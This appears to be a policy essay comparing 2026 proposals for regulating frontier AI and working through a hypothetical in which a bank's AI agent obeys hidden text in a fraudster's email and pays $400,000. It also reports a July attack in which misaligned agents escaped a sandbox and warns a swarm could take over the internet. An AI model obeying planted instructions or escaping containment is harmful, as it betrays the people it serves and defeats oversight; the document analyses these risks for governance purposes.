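Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the most widely discussed company proposal in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents could behave. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

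Amodei's September essay proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei considers the evaluators essential because without them outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping its promises. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

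On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles:

- Developers would assess risks when they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
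- Independent evaluators would have employee-like access.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Officials could block a model whose safeguards fell short of the standard for its level of capability.

The waiting period limits the speed of recursive self-improvement. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about six model generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. During the wait, it can still use the new model for safety and security research.

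The limit would be hard to define. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. If the law covered only models that design their successors unaided, a company could avoid the limit by keeping one researcher in the process.

Amodei's principles go further than a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress a few weeks earlier. Under that draft, the government could block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The government would also have had to show a court that the danger was imminent, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after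 a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would place AI companies under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also override state AI laws. The newsletter AI Central describes the duty as one to design products that minimise catastrophic risks, with federal assessments to check them.

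In the same week of September, OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements, including testing standards, independent audits and incident reporting. It had already published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, which Khan (2026) examined provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but does not say who should enforce them.

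Senator Maria Cantwell's framework gives a larger role to a public body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, NIST would write the standards, and auditors would have to confirm that a developer met them before the developer released a model.

State legislators Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws, want faster action. In September they asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework among themselves, with third parties checking compliance. In a statement quoted by KTVU, they said the framework would not replace government action, which they expect to be slower than the technology.

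| Proposal | Who sets the standards | Who tests | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles (November) | Federal law sets a minimum; states can often go further | Government agencies or licensed third parties, plus evaluators inside the company | Officials, even during training or internal use |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Federal law, overriding some state laws | Evaluators, who need no licence | A court, at the government's request |
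| Senate duty-of-care draft (September) | Federal law, overriding state AI laws | The federal government | The federal government |
| OpenAI's call (September) | National requirements | Independent auditors | Not among its main elements |
| Cantwell's framework (October) | NIST | Government and independent experts | No release before an audit |
| Mutually Agreed Pacing (September) | The companies, jointly | Third parties | Depends on what the companies agree |

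Under all six proposals, developers would build most of the safeguards. Amodei wants existing civil liability to continue, so that a company that follows every safety rule must still pay for damage its carelessness causes. Anthropic's June policy framework had also proposed fines that would be linked to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*.

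Other proposals focus on information. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would require developers to explain publicly how they decide to use a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential risk summaries, and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to the summary by Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue more generally in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain both development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

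Some lawmakers think these proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, considers a ban or pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. A ban would also require someone to decide when a model is too powerful, which would take much the same testing as the other proposals.

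#### The power that already exists

The federal government can already stop a model, though it has published few rules for doing so. An executive order of June 2026 told a group led by the National Security Agency to arrange access to new models for up to 30 days before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) reports that the White House intends to keep the resulting framework secret. In the weeks after the executive order, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

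De Mooy accepts that officials may need to keep their tests classified, but wants them to publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as they have long done for encryption and computer hardware. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* recommends that any decision to block a model have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. Both suggestions would make the power to block models easier to trust, and publishing the thresholds would also let companies prepare for a review.

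None of the federal proposals is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which improves a bill's prospects, but the White House may resist, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Until a bill becomes law, the companies' promises remain voluntary.

### Objections

Many critics distrust the proposals because of who wrote them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was leading the race he wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. AI Central complains that the companies whose engineering caused the July incident largely wrote the response to it.

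Amodei agrees that large technology companies shouldn't regulate themselves, which is why he asks for legislation. A company's support for these measures doesn't make them bad ideas, and independent groups have proposed similar ones. The blueprint from ARI, the advocacy group that had criticised California's law, combines federal standards with outside assurance and quarterly disclosures about how far companies have automated their own research.

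The objection is stronger on details. Anthropic's October draft and Amodei's November principles both let the government block a dangerous model, but the draft's conditions would have made that power very hard to use. Companies can influence a law most through thresholds and definitions, which few voters will read. Lorica seems right that regulators need the laboratories' technical advice but that the laboratories shouldn't write the rules.

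#### Costs for smaller companies

AI Central also argues that audits and embedded evaluators suit companies that can afford large legal and compliance departments. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion.

Size thresholds exempt most small companies. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A start-up that adapts an existing model would have no obligations under it. The burden would still differ among companies above the thresholds, but a regulator could reduce that difference by paying for some of the testing or charging fees in proportion to revenue.

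AI Central says that open-weight developers have no central organisation in which to place an evaluator. This is true of some volunteer projects, but companies such as Moonshot and Z.AI have offices, staff and training clusters like any other developer. Evaluators could work there until the company publishes the weights.

#### Do the remedies fit the July attack?

The security researcher Dan Guido called the attack "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". AI Central takes this to mean that the proposals address the wrong problem, because duties of care, audits and evaluators don't fix a sandbox.

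Since July, OpenAI has itself tightened the isolation of its training systems. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before the model is released to the public.

But no law obliges OpenAI to keep these protections, and its competitors may not have them. Lorica considers security requirements for training the least controversial idea under discussion. Cantwell's standards would specifically cover agents that escape from secure test environments, and Amodei's evaluators could check engineering "at the level of nuts and bolts", a phrase quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. So some of the remedies do address engineering. The criticism applies better to the Senate's duty of care, under which a company would have to work out for itself that a shared package store is a dangerous route to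 the internet.

#### Reviewers who depend on the developer

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky mortgage investments received top grades. Lorica fears that AI testing firms could develop the same conflict of interest. He prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which has long used independent standards to test how products fail.

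The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June framework would require a developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A rating and assignment system would also discourage "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the most lenient reviewer. But hiring an evaluator creates a financial tie. It would be safer if every large developer paid into a common fund, and a public body used the money to hire evaluators and then assigned them to companies.

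Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company if it needs an invitation, which gives it a reason to be polite, as METR acknowledged after investigating the July attack. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is useful because a bank can't send its supervisors away when it dislikes their findings. Embedded evaluators would need a similar legal right to stay, and a right to report to the government without the company's permission.

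### How to divide the duties

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a long-running dispute over whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Some favour regulating uses so that developers stay free to experiment, while others favour regulating models to spare the many businesses that use them. Carnegie finds serious problems with both approaches and notes that rules on uses can be more burdensome than rules on models.

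It is more practical to assign each duty separately, by asking who knows most about the danger, who can reduce it most cheaply, and who can pay if it causes harm. In July the answer to all three questions was OpenAI. It knew that its agents were good at hacking, could have cut their route to the internet, and could afford to compensate Hugging Face.

The knowledge of an AI system's risks, the ability to change the system and the money to pay for harm often belong to different parties. A hospital knows its patients better than the developer of its AI system does, but can't retrain the model. A small software company may be the only one that understands its product, yet be unable to pay for the harm the product does. Shavell showed that liability gives such a company too little reason to be careful, so it needs a safety rule, compulsory insurance or a wealthier partner that shares the responsibility.

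The protocol study adds that whoever receives a duty needs the access, tools and authority to perform it. A bank, for instance, can't be responsible for the contents of a model's training data if the developer won't disclose them.

### A bank's agent pays a fraudster

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to handle payment requests that its business customers send by email. The agent runs on a model from another company. A fraudster poses as a builder whom one customer regularly pays, and emails to say that the builder has a new account. Hidden text in the email tells the agent that the customer has already approved the change. The agent sends $400,000 to the fraudster.

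The bank could have prevented this by phoning the customer, on a number it already had, before paying a new account. Suppose it receives 2,000 fraudulent emails a year and the agent follows the instructions in 0.21% of them, the rate at which planted instructions worked on Astra in OpenAI's tests. At $400,000 per fraud, the bank would lose about $1.68 million a year. Calling to check 20,000 new accounts a year at $15 a call would cost $300,000 and, if the calls stopped 95% of the frauds, would save about $1.6 million. The developer can't make these calls, because it doesn't know the customers or control the payments.

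The developer has a different advantage because it can improve the model for every bank at once. Once the calls are in place, halving the model's error rate would save this bank only $42,000 a year, but it would save 500 similar banks a total of $21 million a year. The improvement may be well worth making even though no single bank would pay for it.

| Party | Main duties | Why this party |
|---|---|---|
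| Model developer | Test the model against planted instructions; tell banks the results and warn them when an update changes them; fix serious weaknesses | It knows the model best and can improve it for everyone |
| Bank | Confirm new accounts by phone; make the payment system refuse unconfirmed ones; keep logs; refund the customer | It controls payments, knows the customers and can afford the refund |
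| Auditor | Send the agent realistic fraudulent emails; look for ways around the confirmation | It didn't build the system and can compare several banks |
| Regulator | Set a minimum check; collect incident reports; order banks to take agents off payments if an attack spreads | It can see a pattern across banks and has legal authority |
| Court | Divide the loss if the bank and the developer disagree | It can make both hand over logs and test results |

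The bank should also be responsible for the link between its inbox and its payment system, because it chose to connect them. In the protocol study, nobody was responsible for this kind of link. The confirmation needs to be part of the payment system, because an instruction in the agent's prompt would leave the decision to the model the fraudster had just deceived.

#### Who bears the loss

The customer could not inspect the model or the payment system, so the bank should refund the money first. It could then try to recover some of it from the developer. A court should look at which of them neglected its own duty, because the bank would have little reason to make the calls if the developer always had to pay, and the developer would have less reason to improve the model if the bank always did.

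Lorica warns that it can be hard to tell a fault in a model from a mistake by the company using it. Good records would make this easier, because engineers could send the same email to the same version of the model a thousand times and compare the result with the rate the developer had reported to the bank. If the developer had reported 0.21% and an update had raised the rate to 5% without warning, the developer should bear much of the loss. If the bank had stopped making calls to save money, it should bear most of the loss.

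The answer also depends on who can pay. Suppose the bank had bought the agent from a small software company with $2 million in assets. Five such frauds would use up those assets. The bank could require the company to carry insurance, but Lorica doubts that insurers have enough data to price the risk. Until they do, the bank should expect to bear most of these losses itself, which is another reason to make the calls.

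#### Where the proposals would differ

A theft of $400,000 is far too small to count as a catastrophe, so most of the federal proposals would affect it only indirectly. They would still differ over what a state could do, such as whether it could require every AI agent that handles payments to confirm new accounts with a person.

Under Amodei's principles the state could probably keep this rule, because federal law would only set a minimum. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the new safety rules would apply alongside existing tort law, which lets people sue for harm. So the bank could sue a careless developer even if the model had passed every federal test. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that the company's June framework had also left consumer protection to the states.

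The Senate draft would override state AI laws, so the rule might disappear, depending on the wording. A state law about AI agents could be overridden, while a law that required confirmation of every new account, whether a person or a program made the payment, might survive. If the federal duty covered only catastrophic risks, it would not replace the lost state rule.

The proposals would differ again if the attack spread. If the same hidden text worked 5,000 times, the thefts would total $2 billion, exceeding the $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's October draft. The government would still have to persuade a court that the danger was imminent, and the two sides could argue over whether thousands of separate thefts count as one catastrophe. Under Amodei's November principles, officials could block the model themselves through a set procedure. This would be faster but would protect the developer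 less against a mistaken decision.

Blocking the model would be excessive in either case, because it would also stop schools and hospitals from using it. A banking regulator could order banks to stop using agents for payments until the developer fixed the weakness. Officials therefore need the power to stop one dangerous use of a model as well as to block the model entirely.

The bank's calls and the developer's training are substitutes by the first section's test, because halving the model's error rate saves the bank $840,000 a year without the calls but only $42,000 with them. The auditor's test and the regulator's authority are complements, because finding a way around the confirmation prevents more fraud if the regulator can make the bank fix it.
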